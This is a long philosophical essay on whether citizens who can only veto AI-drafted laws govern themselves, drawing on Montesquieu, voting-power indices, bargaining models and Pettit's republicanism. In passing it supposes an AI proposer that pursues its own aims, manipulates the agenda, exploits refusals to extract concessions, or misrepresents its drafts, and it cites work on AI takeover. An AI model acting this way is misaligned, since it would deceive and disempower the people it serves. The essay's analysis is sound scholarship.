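# Whether a power to refuse is enough for human self-determination

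## What it means to refuse a decision and to author one

A veto is a power to stop what someone else has proposed. Constitutions usually give it to a president, a monarch or an upper chamber, as a check on the body that makes the laws. Political philosophers and constitutional lawyers have long disagreed about how much a veto is worth to its holder. The disagreement has a new application now that AI systems write laws, plans and policies, because they could come to make every proposal while humans keep only the veto.

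Suppose an AI system drafts every law in a country. An assembly of 100 citizens has 30 days to reject each draft. If the assembly rejects it, the old law stays in force; otherwise the draft becomes law. The assembly cannot amend a draft, request a law on a subject of its choosing, or repeal a law once the 30 days have passed. Suppose also that the system drafts competently and that the assembly's rejections are always carried out. Do these citizens govern themselves if their assembly can stop any new law but cannot initiate one?

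The citizens have a power to refuse, meaning they can stop a proposal so that the default stands. The default is whatever happens after a refusal; here, the old law stays in force. They lack the power to author, which means raising a question, setting the aim that a law should serve, and drafting or amending the text. In a veto-only arrangement, AI makes every proposal and humans may only accept or refuse.

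The difference between refusing a decision and authoring one appears when the citizens want something that is neither the draft nor the default. Suppose the old law caps rents, the draft abolishes the cap, and most of the assembly wants to keep the cap for existing tenants but exempt new buildings. The assembly can only accept the draft or keep the old law, so it will get the law most members want only if the system happens to draft it.

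Self-determination is harder to define without deciding the question in advance. A person is self-determining to the extent that her own judgment and will settle how she lives. A people is self-determining to the extent that its members together settle the laws and arrangements they live under, without another party doing so for them. "Settle" is deliberately loose, because requiring people to make their laws would rule out the assembly by definition, while requiring them only to accept their laws would make it count as self-determining by definition.

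The personal and political cases are similar, but they differ in who holds the veto. A woman whose AI planner proposes one job, one flat and one suitor at a time can turn down any of them on her own. The hundred citizens hold their veto as a body, so a member who wants to reject a draft can't stop it without enough allies. In both cases, the size of a decision doesn't show whether people have to originate it themselves. An essay in Tech Policy Press on leaving choices to AI argues that most of us think some high-stakes decisions can properly go to an AI system, so it isn't enough to say that people may delegate lunch and toothpaste but should keep the choice of where to live and whom to marry.

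### Montesquieu's two faculties

Montesquieu's *Of the Constitution of England* (1748) contains a classic statement of the distinction between refusing and authoring. It separates a faculty of resolving (*faculté de statuer*) from a faculty of preventing (*faculté d'empêcher*), which his English translators call the power of rejecting. Resolving means ordaining something by one's own authority or amending what others have ordained, while preventing means annulling a resolution that someone else has taken, as the tribunes could in Rome. Since amending counts as resolving, the assembly would hold more than a veto if it could rewrite even one clause of a draft.

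Montesquieu wrote that whoever may reject may also approve, but that this approval derives from the power to reject and only declares that he does not mean to use it. On this view, the assembly's vote for a draft contributes nothing to the law that 30 days of silence would not have contributed.

In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws*, which treats liberty as a matter of one power checking another, Montesquieu then assigned the faculties of resolving and rejecting to different bodies. On taxation, the hereditary nobles may reject but not resolve, since they might be tempted to serve their own interests. The monarch may reject laws to defend his office, but he does not need a right to propose them, and liberty would be lost if he could resolve. The people's representatives do the resolving. Montesquieu reasoned that in a free country every free agent "ought to be his own governor", so legislative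 power belongs to the whole people, who in a large state have to act through deputies. A veto-only arrangement reverses this by putting citizens in the king's position and the AI system in that of their representatives.

Montesquieu would not necessarily have called the assembly unfree. He defined a subject's political liberty as a tranquillity of mind that comes from each person's opinion of his own safety, and a veto can serve that well. Earlier in Book XI, he complained that people had confused the power of the people with their liberty. He also thought the people were collectively incapable of "active resolutions", meaning decisions that someone must then carry out, and he would have limited their role in government to choosing representatives.

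Montesquieu's account of early Rome gives more support to a defender of refusal. He writes that under the first kings, the senate debated business before it reached the people, whose part in legislation was to consent. Yet when Tarquin enacted laws against their consent, the people "recollected that they were legislators" and drove him out. Montesquieu here counts a people with little more than a right of consent as legislators. The phrase is a rhetorical flourish and therefore weak evidence, and these Romans could also choose their magistrates, a right the 100 citizens in the assembly example are not given. Still, the passage shows that the best-known writer to draw the distinction did not always treat refusal as the lesser power.

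Montesquieu also saw that the value of a refusal depends on what happens by default. A legislature that votes money for the executive each year can stop the executive by withholding its vote. If it grants the money permanently, he warned, the executive no longer depends on it, and a later refusal has no effect. In the assembly example, a refusal keeps the old law in place, which is safe while that law is tolerable. When circumstances have made the law useless, each refusal leaves the citizens under a law that no longer works, and they cannot write a better one.

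### Power over others and power to achieve one's ends

People who worry about arrangements like this one often call the result "disempowerment". Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separated several meanings of the word, starting from two notions of power that philosophers and political scientists commonly distinguish. One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. A party has power to achieve things to the extent that it can take a broad range of actions, and for a person the most important of these is building a flourishing life.

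Bales derived from these notions different ways AI might disempower people. They suffer domination when something holds illegitimate power over them. They suffer incapacitation when they lose the power to build desirable day-to-day lives, such as by finding food and shelter or forming friendships. They suffer disenfranchisement to the extent that humans lack influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

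A veto is mostly power over others. When the assembly rejects a draft, officials must go on applying the old law. This is a real check on the state, and it may protect citizens from domination. Philip Pettit gives powers of this kind great weight in his theory of freedom. The citizens' power to achieve their ends is weaker. They can preserve whatever the present law secures, but any purpose that needs a new law, such as the mixed rent rule, depends on what the system proposes.

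The assembly loses its power to achieve ends because a rule reserves proposals to the AI, not because the AI is skilled. Bales pointed out that domination requires someone who is dominated, while one person can gain power to achieve things without anyone else losing it. His example is a researcher whose cure for cancer may make her rich and leave everyone else more able to live as they wish. Similarly, a system that can write a sound housing law in a minute takes nothing away from citizens who can also write one, and it adds to what they can do if they can give it instructions. Legislators who instruct a drafting system and citizens who receive its drafts may end up with identical texts but have quite different relations to them.

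The 100 citizens and their neighbours might not be incapacitated at all. They could be well housed, healthy and free to spend their days as they like, perhaps more so than under laws they made themselves. Anyone who denies that they govern themselves therefore has to say what they lack despite living well.

Disenfranchisement comes in degrees, and the assembly's members are partly disenfranchised because they can stop the country from moving in a given direction but cannot choose one. The closest case in Bales is a future in which AI systems leave Earth to humans and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans flourish on Earth but have no say in the larger course of events. Bales classed this as a form of disenfranchisement but left it somewhat open whether it is also disempowerment, because he found it hard to separate what to call it from whether it is bad. The same difficulty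 applies to the assembly, and defining the terms will not resolve it.

Bales was writing about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power and have no concern for human flourishing. The assembly example involves no takeover, so we can use his terms without adopting his assessment of the danger. A people could reach the assembly's position without any seizure of power, through what writers on AI call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them step by step.

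### Drafting and approval in 2026

Parts of the arrangement already exist. In Kingsland, Georgia, a city of 20,000, city manager Lee Spell had ChatGPT write ordinances that the council then passed, according to a Transformer investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. One anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt of about ten words, and the council adopted it 4–0 four days later. For a water ordinance, Spell typed one sentence, ChatGPT offered a "fully formatted ordinance", and he answered "yes" 40 seconds later. The council approved the resulting package almost verbatim. Spell told Transformer that every ordinance gets human review.

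No AI system had the sole right to propose in Kingsland. Spell chose the subjects, and nothing in the account suggests that the council had lost its power to amend. The case is instructive because the people who had the power to author the text supplied so little of its content. The city's water superintendent, who had read the water ordinance before it went to the council, did not recognise its $50 inspection fee and said that its annual $25 registration fee should have been a one-time charge. While drafting the ordinance, a person or an AI system had decided what residents would pay.

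The council could also repeal a law, which the 100 citizens could not. In March it passed a data center ordinance 3–0, and two months later it rescinded the ordinance after it emerged that there had been no public hearing. Repeal is an act of authorship, and Montesquieu counted it among the legislator's powers. The citizens' veto lapses after 30 days, so they would have had to wait for the AI system to draft the repeal.

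In Washington, humans still do much of the writing of legislation, or at least the rewriting. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reported that congressional staff use Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, and that the lawyers who turn proposals into statutory text say repairs take longer than drafting would. For example, a chatbot that defines "state" as the 50 states may shut Washington, D.C. and tribal nations out of a federal program, according to Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*, a Swedish account of reporting by Politico. A lawyer who corrects the definition is using the power to author, whereas an assembly limited to a veto would have to accept the program with the exclusion or reject the whole program.

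Kazakhstan's parliament, the Qurultay, used its own legal AI model, built on more than 800,000 legal acts, to draft a bill on children's safety online. Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill* quotes the deputy Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva as saying that AI "does not determine the content of public policy" and reports her statement that deputies reviewed and refined every proposal. But the deputy speaker, Dinara Zakiyeva, said the platform helped develop the measures themselves, and deputies also used it to assess the problem the bill addresses. If both descriptions are accurate, the deputies had the final say on the text but relied partly on the platform to decide what it should be about.

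Politicians have begun to argue over this distinction. In Fulton County, Georgia, Commissioner Dana Barrett accused colleagues of submitting resolutions written by AI. "We didn't elect the AI," she said. Commissioner Marvin Arrington Jr., who neither confirmed nor denied using it, replied, "Technology does not cast a vote." That reply would be enough if self-government meant only voting on proposals, but Arrington added that technology does not set policy priorities either. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that Barrett proposes a committee process in which humans can debate and edit AI drafts before any vote. Both commissioners thus give elected officials a role beyond refusal.

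The legal theorist Mauro Zamboni holds that the question is now what role AI may legitimately play in legislatures, rather than whether they should use it. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), he separates epistemic functions, such as gathering, comparing and communicating knowledge, from legislative judgment, which he connects with democratic authorisation. Drafting doesn't fit neatly into either category, as the Kingsland fees show. Bentham's Bulldog goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), arguing for transferring most high-stakes decisions to AI. A discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, considers whether humans should be able to reverse such a transfer.

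### Three answers

One answer to the question about the assembly is that refusal is enough, because nobody can impose a new law on these citizens against the assembly's will, and most citizens of existing democracies never draft a law either. A second answer is that refusal is worth having but is not self-government, because it can spare people the worst outcomes while someone or something else chooses their aims. The most pessimistic answer is that refusal is only ceremonial, because people keep the right after losing the time, knowledge or alternatives they need to use it.

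These answers do not all address the same question. Whether a power to refuse is enough for self-government is a dispute about what self-determination is, and the assembly's voting record could not resolve it. The charge that the veto is only ceremonial is largely a prediction about what happens to vetoes in use. Someone could consistently believe that self-government requires only an effective power to refuse and that the assembly will have lost that power by its tenth year.

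## Measuring the power to prevent and the power to initiate

James Coleman's *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968, usually cited from its 1971 printing) proposed separate measures of the power to stop a decision and the power to bring one about. Coleman, a mathematical sociologist, thought the game theory of his day suited collective decisions badly because it treated voters as rivals bargaining over a prize of fixed size. When a legislature passes a law, the consequences usually can't be divided among its members. As Leech (2002) explains in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, this led Coleman to compare each member's power with the power of the whole body as well as with that of other members.

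### Coleman's indices

Suppose n voters each vote for or against a proposal. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of votes, and the proposal passes in w of them. A voter is decisive in a passing combination if the proposal would fail without her vote. Let s be the number of passing combinations in which she is decisive. Coleman's three measures are then:

- The body's power to act is w/2ⁿ, the share of all combinations in which something passes.
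- A voter's power to prevent is s/w, the share of passing combinations that she could have stopped by voting no.
- A voter's power to initiate is s/(2ⁿ − w), the share of failing combinations that she could have carried by voting yes.

The same s appears in both individual measures because each passing combination in which she is decisive has a matching failing combination that differs only in her vote. The method counts every combination equally. Leech stresses that this describes what the rules entitle people to do, since nobody supposes that people vote at random. Coleman said that such an analysis could not predict behaviour without further information.

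A person can have full power to initiate and almost no power to prevent. For example, any one person in a building can raise a fire alarm, so the alarm sounds under every combination of choices except the one where nobody acts. In a group of n people, each person's power to initiate is therefore 1, while her power to prevent is 1/(2ⁿ − 1), or about 0.001 when n is 10. A unanimity rule swaps the two figures.

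The UN Security Council, the standard worked example, has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A substantive resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members, so at least four elected members must support it. If we ignore abstentions, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of votes. Heilman (2020), in *Designing Stable Elections*, counts 210 + 252 + 210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 848 in which the resolution passes. Each of these would fail if any one permanent member voted no, so a permanent member has s = 848. Its power to prevent is 848/848 = 1, and its power to initiate is 848/31,920, or about 0.027.

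An elected member is decisive only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes. There are 84 ways to choose those three. An elected member's power to prevent is therefore 84/848, about 0.099, and its power to initiate is 84/31,920, about 0.0026.

In practice the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto since 1946. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, redid the count with abstention as a third option for permanent members and corrected an error in Coleman's table. In their count, an elected member's power to prevent rises to about 0.302, while a permanent member's stays at 1.

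These figures seem to support the view that a veto is a poor substitute for self-government, because a member can have complete power to prevent and almost none to initiate. Keynes made this point when he negotiated the design of the International Monetary Fund for Britain. The United States wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the votes, which would let it block them with its 33%. Keynes objected that the rule would restrict American power to change things as much as it increased American power to stop changes, but the United States got its supermajority. Leech calculates that at the 85% threshold the Fund later used for special decisions, its five largest members have close to zero power on every measure, except that the American power to prevent is 1.

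Coleman's power to initiate has little to do with who drafts proposals. Dividing it by the power to prevent cancels s and leaves w/(2ⁿ − w), which is the same for every member of the body and is about 0.027 on the Security Council. A permanent member scores low on initiating because resolutions are hard for anyone to pass there, and its score would be the same whether it wrote every resolution or none.

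### An AI and a human who must both agree

The problem is easiest to see with two voters. Suppose a law needs the agreement of one AI system and one human. Of the four combinations of votes, only the one with two yes votes passes the law, so w = 1. Each party is decisive in that combination, so each has s = 1, a power to prevent of 1/1 = 1 and a power to initiate of 1/3. These values stay the same if the AI writes every proposal and the human writes none, because the calculation has no term for where proposals come from.

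If the AI is not counted as a voter, because it will never vote against its own drafts, the measures describe the human's position even less accurately. With the human as the only voter, there are two possible combinations of votes, and one of them passes the law. She is decisive in that one, so she scores 1 on both the power to prevent and the power to initiate. Leech points out that these are a dictator's scores, but she has never chosen the subject of a law or any of its wording.

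Indices built from yes and no votes therefore do not measure authorship, but they do show how people share a veto. If a simple majority of the 100 citizens in the assembly example decides each draft, Heilman's formula for majority votes gives each citizen about an 8% chance of being decisive, whether or not the citizens wrote the draft.

Political scientists who study the European Union have made a similar complaint. *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* (1999) argues that no refinement of the indices can capture changes in which institution sets the agenda. Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, showed how much this omission can matter. In his model, a committee divides a sum of money. Each round, a random draw selects one member to propose a division, with odds fixed in advance by the rules. If enough members approve, the division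 takes effect. Otherwise they try again, and the delay makes the money worth less to them. He proved that, for any ordinary voting rule and any level of patience, one can produce any expected division of the money by choosing the members' odds of proposing.

In one of Kalandrakis's examples, a committee of four can pass a proposal only with the votes of one particular member, who therefore has a veto, and two of the other three. Coleman's power to prevent is 1 for the veto holder and 1/2 for each of the others. But if the veto holder proposes only a fifth of the time, and the others share the remaining chances in suitable proportions, all four can expect a quarter of the money. Votes still matter in Kalandrakis's account, since changing the voting rule while holding everything else fixed changes what people get. Coleman could object that this is a game about dividing spoils, which he thought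 a bad model of legislation. Even so, the example shows that a member's power to prevent does not always predict what that member will receive.

### What a refuser can guarantee

A better way to measure authorship is to ask which outcomes a person can guarantee. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, described each group's power by the sets of outcomes it can force the final result into, and called this description an effectivity function. In *Beyond Ability* (2026), a group can enforce a set of outcomes if it has a strategy that puts the result in that set whatever everyone else does. Enforcing a smaller set takes more power. Someone who can enforce the set containing only law A can guarantee law A, whereas anyone can enforce the set of all possible outcomes by doing nothing.

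Suppose an AI may propose any law, and a woman may only accept or refuse what it proposes. If she refuses everything, she guarantees the default, D. She can also decide in advance which laws she will accept, which guarantees that the result will be either D or one of those laws. But she cannot guarantee a result from any set that leaves D out. If she wants either A or B, for example, the AI can propose C, and then she gets C if she accepts and D if she refuses.

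So the default is the only single outcome that a pure refuser can guarantee, and this guarantee is worth as much to her as the default is. If she rates D at 60 out of 100 and the best available law at 100, she can be sure of 60. If the default is dangerous, she can be sure of very little.

The guarantee also changes over time, because a law she accepts becomes the default for the next draft. Each acceptance raises the guarantee if she judges drafts well, but if she accepts a bad one by mistake, she lowers it and cannot propose a return to the earlier default.

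The AI, like the human, can guarantee only D. It can secure D by proposing no change, but it cannot get a change past a human who refuses everything. Effectivity functions therefore do not distinguish someone who can only propose from someone who can only refuse, though they do distinguish both from someone who holds both powers and can guarantee whichever law she picks. That is still the right comparison for people deciding whether to enter a veto-only arrangement, because they would give up the power to choose and keep only the power to refuse.

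To see the proposer's advantage, we need to consider likely outcomes as well as what each side can guarantee. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) starts from a model that Romer and Rosenthal published in 1978. Two players bargain over a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each has a favourite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it. The proposer knows what the other player wants and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

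Suppose the line measures the strictness of a rent law from 0 to 10. The present law is at 2, the human would like 5, and the AI is pursuing 9. If the human cares only about distance from 5, she will accept anything between 2 and 8. The AI proposes 8, and she ends up no better off than under the old law. If instead the human proposes and the AI can only accept or refuse, she proposes 5, and the AI accepts because 5 is closer to 9 than 2 is. The default and what each side can guarantee are the same in both cases, but the human gets exactly what she wants only when she makes the proposal.

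Repeating the offers need not help her. In Kalandrakis's model, suppose one member has a dictator's vote, meaning that she alone decides whether any division passes, but she never gets to propose. She will accept any offer worth at least as much as waiting. If her expected share is v and a delay of one round reduces its value to a fraction δ, waiting is worth δv, so the other members offer her δv. Since they make all the proposals, v must equal δv. When δ is less than 1, this is possible only if v = 0, which is also what everyone gets if the committee never agrees. Kalandrakis gives a milder case, in which a member with a dictator's vote proposes about 3% of the time and expects a ninth of the money, while two members whose votes never matter expect four-ninths each.

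### Choosing one law out of 1,024

A second way to measure what the refuser lacks is to count the possibilities each power rules out. Suppose a housing law has ten clauses with two possible versions each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible laws. A legislator who chooses one of them rules out the other 1,023, while someone who refuses ten complete drafts rules out only those ten, leaving 1,014. In information theory, one bit is the amount of information that halves the number of possibilities. Choosing the law therefore supplies ten bits, and the ten refusals together supply about 0.014.

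The refuser learns and conveys so little because she has to answer about whole drafts that someone else has picked. If each question concerned a single clause instead, each yes-or-no answer would halve the possibilities, and ten would reduce them from 1,024 to one. An AI system that put the clauses to people one at a time would therefore give them a much larger say with the same number of votes, although somebody would still have to decide what the clauses covered and write both versions of each.

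It also matters whether the refuser can see the alternatives. *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes* (Kirneva and Núñez, 2021) describes elections in which each voter strikes options of her choice and a random draw picks the winner from those left. With ten strikes and all 1,024 laws in view, a voter could remove the ten she most feared. A person who sees only the drafts that the AI sends can use her refusals only on those.

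An assembly that can refuse enough drafts can choose its law, because rejecting 1,023 of the 1,024 possible laws leaves only one. At 30 days per draft, however, rejecting that many would take 84 years. The assembly would also need an assurance that the system will eventually propose every possible law, which a veto does not provide.

The count treats all laws as equally different from one another, so it can exaggerate the loss. If the citizens care about only one of the ten clauses, 512 of the laws are equally good for them, and an acceptable draft may arrive early. If the only possible laws are the draft and the default, a single refusal decides the outcome, so the power to refuse is the same as the power to choose.

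### When refusals influence the next proposal

The count would also be misleading if the proposer learned from refusals. If the AI worked out from a rejected draft that the citizens objected to its third clause, that one refusal would rule out 512 laws, and ten equally informative refusals would identify the law the citizens want. A veto could then give the citizens much of the power they would have if they wrote the law themselves, provided that the AI interpreted their refusals correctly and wanted to act on them.

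Learning can help the refuser even when the proposer has aims of its own. In a standard economic argument, a seller who cannot commit to a price loses most of the advantage of naming it, because the buyer knows that the price will fall if she waits. By the same reasoning, a proposer who does not know what the refuser wants, and cannot promise to stop making offers, would have to moderate them repeatedly. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* describes a way around this, called leapfrogging. The proposer first makes an offer that only the refusers with least to gain from change will accept. If the refuser turns it down, the proposer infers that she stands to gain more and has less reason to moderate later offers. This way, the proposer can do as well as if it could commit to its offers from the start.

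A proposer that shares the refuser's aims would have no reason to use such tactics, and the refuser might then get the law she wants in the first draft. Widgrén and Napel (2012), in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, give a reason not to count this as power. An outcome may be close to what someone wants through luck, so their measure, which includes agenda setting, defines power as pivotal influence on the outcome. Citizens who receive the draft they want from an AI have influence if it would have sent a different draft had they wanted something different; otherwise they have been lucky. Even if they have influence, they still depend on the AI continuing to respond to them.

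Citizens could try to make the AI respond by announcing that they will refuse every draft on other subjects until they receive a rent law that exempts new buildings. An AI that wanted its other drafts to pass would have a reason to comply, and the citizens would gain some control over the agenda using only their power to refuse. The threat works only if they can bear living under the old laws longer than the AI is willing to go without new ones, and in the meantime they have to reject drafts they would otherwise have welcomed.

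## How a power to refuse protects against domination

A veto can protect people even if it never gets them a law they want, because it can stop someone else from treating them as he pleases. The political philosopher Philip Pettit developed the best-known modern account of this protection. He starts from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. A slave with an easygoing master might do as she liked all day, but only because he let her, and he could change his mind at any time. For Pettit, depending on another's will in this way makes her unfree even if the master never interferes. Pettit calls this dependence domination and freedom from it non-domination. Philosophers who share this ideal of freedom call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic.

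### Power to interfere at will

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines a person as dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere with it at will, or more or less at will. Interfering means removing one of her options, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it to her, or credibly threatening to do any of these. In one of his examples, an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about politics. Even if he lets her say what she likes at election time, she speaks with his permission.

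Some powers of this kind matter more than others. Pettit is most concerned with the basic liberties, which are the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as moving house, associating with others and managing their own affairs. On his account, people have enough security in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He doesn't think this requires absolute protection, and social norms can provide some of the protection needed.

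The case for a veto rests on the idea that nobody interferes with a person at will if she controls the interference. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit imagines someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses to hand the key back at once, she interferes with his choice, but on terms that he set. The state is a harder case because people can't opt out of it, and it taxes and punishes them whether or not they agree. Pettit concludes that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they control how it interferes with them.

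According to the same book, people control a process only if they influence it and their influence gives it a direction they seek. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel at random influences where the car goes without controlling it. Pettit wants citizens to have an equal share of influence over government and to use it to push government in a direction they can all accept. The drinker met the standard for control because he gave instructions, whereas someone who can only say "stop" gives direction in a much weaker sense.

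### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, explained why a people needs two forms of control. He thinks democracy should make government follow public reasons, the considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to its decisions, even if they weigh them differently. Government can fail at this by overlooking a policy that public reasons support (a false negative) or by adopting one that serves only a faction (a false positive). Elections, in which the people act as authors of policy, guard against false negatives because candidates compete to find policies worth proposing. Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and protest guard against false positives by letting people act as editors, who challenge what government has done.

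The second role is modelled on a newspaper editor's. Editors have what Pettit calls virtual control over articles they leave alone, because they could have intervened. They share responsibility for those articles with the writer. They have inhibitory control when writers expect an objection and censor themselves. They have interventional control when they reject a piece, amend it or negotiate a revision.

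The 100 citizens in the assembly example have virtual control over every draft they let through. They also have inhibitory control if the AI adjusts its drafts to avoid rejection. But their interventional control is limited to rejecting drafts. Newspaper editors can also give writers guidelines and ask them to consult early, and Pettit remarks that negotiation often makes an editor look like a co-author. The assembly can do none of this. A veto-only arrangement therefore removes the authorial half of popular control and much of the editorial half.

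The citizens also hold their veto as a body, whereas Pettit gives editorial power to individuals and small groups. He wants it to protect them from majorities as well as elites, so anyone who believes a law serves a faction should be able to challenge it and trigger an impartial review. If the assembly needs a majority to reject a draft, a member whom the draft would harm has no recourse when most others stand to gain.

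Pettit's scheme does not give a challenger a personal veto. She has to argue that public reasons fail to support the law, and a tribunal may disagree. A personal veto would require no argument, so a landlord could block a sound fire-safety law just to save money. If everyone had one, very few laws would pass, and the public would keep missing out on policies that its shared reasons support.

Pettit's history of the two-dimensional ideal includes a scheme that resembles the assembly. The seventeenth-century English republican James Harrington wanted a small senate to propose measures and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them. A defender of the veto-only arrangement could therefore cite a republican precedent. In Harrington's scheme, however, citizens elected the senate and replaced a third of it each year, so they had some say over who wrote the proposals, whereas the AI system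 is not elected.

An AI might nonetheless make a good author by one of Pettit's tests. People can argue against a decision only if someone made it for reasons, and Pettit thinks that referendums often fail to supply coherent ones. For example, three citizens might vote on whether to build a flood wall, whether the wall would require a new tax, and whether to levy the tax. Ann votes yes, no, no; Ben votes no, yes, no; and Cara votes yes to all three. Each is consistent, but different majorities want the wall, agree that it requires the tax, and reject the tax. A party or committee can notice the conflict and reconsider more easily than a whole population can.

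An AI that wrote every law as part of a coherent programme, and recorded its reasons, would give editors reasons they could dispute. But the assembly could break up the programme by voting on one draft at a time. If it accepted the wall and rejected the tax, it could not then repeal the wall, so the AI would have to decide how to reconcile the two votes. Pettit warned that any body assigned to interpret inconsistent referendums would take power from the people.

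### What the AI could still do at will

Without the authorial half, the citizens have a check that works against only some uses of power. It works best when the AI tries to impose a change. If the AI drafts a law that lets police search homes without a warrant, the assembly can reject it, and the police will still need a warrant. On Pettit's account, this protection is valuable even if the AI never drafts such a law, because the citizens don't have to hope that it won't.

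The protection depends on what members understand during the 30 days. An AI that explains its own drafts could misrepresent one. Pettit counts misrepresentation as interference in itself, and a veto doesn't help people who don't realise they should use it. He therefore makes transparency a precondition of editorial power, meaning that it must be clear what government is doing and how it claims to justify it.

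The veto does not help citizens when the AI withholds a benefit. Suppose the old law lets employers fire workers for their political views, and most citizens want to forbid this. If the AI never drafts a ban, the assembly has nothing to reject, and workers stay under their employers' power. Republicans have a particular reason to object, because they expect the state to protect citizens from domination by one another. Pettit also notes that the liberties that need protection change with technology and culture, so citizens who can only preserve old laws will lose protection over time.

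It is less clear that the AI itself dominates anyone by withholding the ban. Failing to offer a new option seems different from removing an existing one, and a shop that declines to stock a customer's favourite tea has no real power over her. In *Republicanism* (1997), however, Pettit counted some omissions as interference, including a pharmacist's refusal, without good reason, to sell urgently needed medicine. The AI's refusal is closer to the pharmacist's, since the workers need the law and cannot get it from anyone else.

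The AI also decides what gets proposed. It could offer to abolish the rent cap every year and never offer the mixed rule that most members want. Pettit mentions agenda-setting as a way of removing an option, so his definition seems to cover this case. The citizens lack the mixed rule as an option only because the arrangement lets no one but the AI make proposals. A defender of the arrangement might reply that the AI has taken nothing from the citizens, since they never had this option, but the same reasoning would imply that a master takes nothing from a slave by forbidding her to leave.

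Citizens might still get new laws by protesting. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh's work on Victorian Britain, where the state took responsibility for conditions in factories and on emigrant ships, and for the treatment of children, after cycles of publicised abuse, public outrage and government response. MacDonagh attributed the changes to the government's fear of seeming unresponsive rather than to the election of reformers. This is good evidence that people can get laws by contesting as well as by authoring them. But Victorian ministers had reasons to fear the public, and an AI that nobody can dismiss has none unless its designers give it one. In that case, the citizens depend on its continuing goodwill.

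### Being shut out without being dominated

Reformers could try to close these gaps by setting up an independent court that reviews what the AI leaves out as well as what it drafts. If the court could order the AI to produce a missing law, the AI would no longer act at will. The citizens would live under good laws that nobody could abuse, but still would not make any of them.

The political theorist Patchen Markell argued in "The Insufficiency of Non-Domination" (2008) that people in such a position may have lost something that Pettit's ideal does not capture. Domination concerns who controls what happens, but Markell thought we should also care whether people are involved in what happens. He called displacing them from that involvement "usurpation". A power can usurp even when it is firmly controlled. *Two Complaints about Undemocratic Exclusion* uses the same distinction to explain why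 people object to being left out of decisions. They may complain that they are exposed to arbitrary interference, or that someone decided for them without involving them. The chapter holds that people can feel wrongfully excluded from a decision for reasons other than its outcome.

A person can be free from domination without being fully self-determining. For example, a daughter might take over her elderly father's cooking, make the meals he likes and change anything he dislikes. She doesn't dominate him, but he may still miss cooking.

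Republicans can reply that the power to displace people is a power over them. If the father can have his kitchen back by asking, his daughter is doing him a favour. If he can't, she controls whether he cooks and dominates him in that respect. The citizens are worse off, because they can't end the AI's monopoly on proposals. Pettit's account of control in *On the People's Terms* strengthens this reply, since people can't direct government once someone else has displaced them from doing so. *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (Pettit 2024) similarly defines democracy by how far its institutions give ordinary people shared control.

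Pettit's earlier work makes the reply harder to sustain. In 2002, he valued elections largely as a way of finding policies that public reasons support, and he explicitly preferred this view of democracy to one in which a people asserts its collective will. If the point of authorship is to find good policies, and an AI finds them more reliably than competing candidates do, there is a strong case for giving it that role. To resist that case, a republican has to value popular direction for its own sake, or as a safeguard in case the AI stops looking for such policies.

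The reply also doesn't cover citizens who could take back the power to propose whenever they liked, and had kept the skills to use it, but didn't for 50 years. Nobody dominates them, but Markell's concern still applies because they have no part in making the laws they live under. A republican can agree that political activity is worth having but deny that people lose freedom by choosing to do without it. This disagreement matters less in the assembly example, because the citizens there have no part in making the laws and no way to regain one.

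### Courts, commissions and ordinary people

Some democrats have criticised Pettit's emphasis on contestation by asking who does the contesting. Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie ?*, objects that unelected institutions come close to monopolising it. Courts, regulators and expert commissions overrule citizens and their representatives, or decide in their place, for the sake of better results. She argues that without closer democratic control, these bodies may be contesting democracy itself instead of improving it. She exempts the press, associations and social movements from this criticism.

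Roussin also distrusts the idea that politics is a search for correct answers, because it treats conflicts of interest as misunderstandings that intelligent people can clear up. If she is right, institutional contestation favours an elite with the expertise to run it. *Counter-Control & Republican Democracy* finds a related problem within Pettit's own theory, arguing that his commitment to equal influence rules out certain electoral systems and calls for lower social and economic barriers to legislative office. It also says he neglects the power elected legislators have over other citizens in controlling the direction of the law.

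Pettit had defended unelected bodies before Roussin wrote. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) argued that politicians should not be judges in their own cause, as they would be if they drew their own constituency boundaries. He thought electoral pressure distorted criminal sentencing too. In the 1988 US presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a crime committed by a Massachusetts prisoner on furlough, although the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere, and politicians learned never to seem lenient. Pettit proposed a sentencing commission that would represent experts and the public, with parliament keeping ultimate control at arm's length. In a keynote handout, Pettit (2024) still urged his audience not to privilege election, because electing certain officials would give them motives that could conflict with their role.

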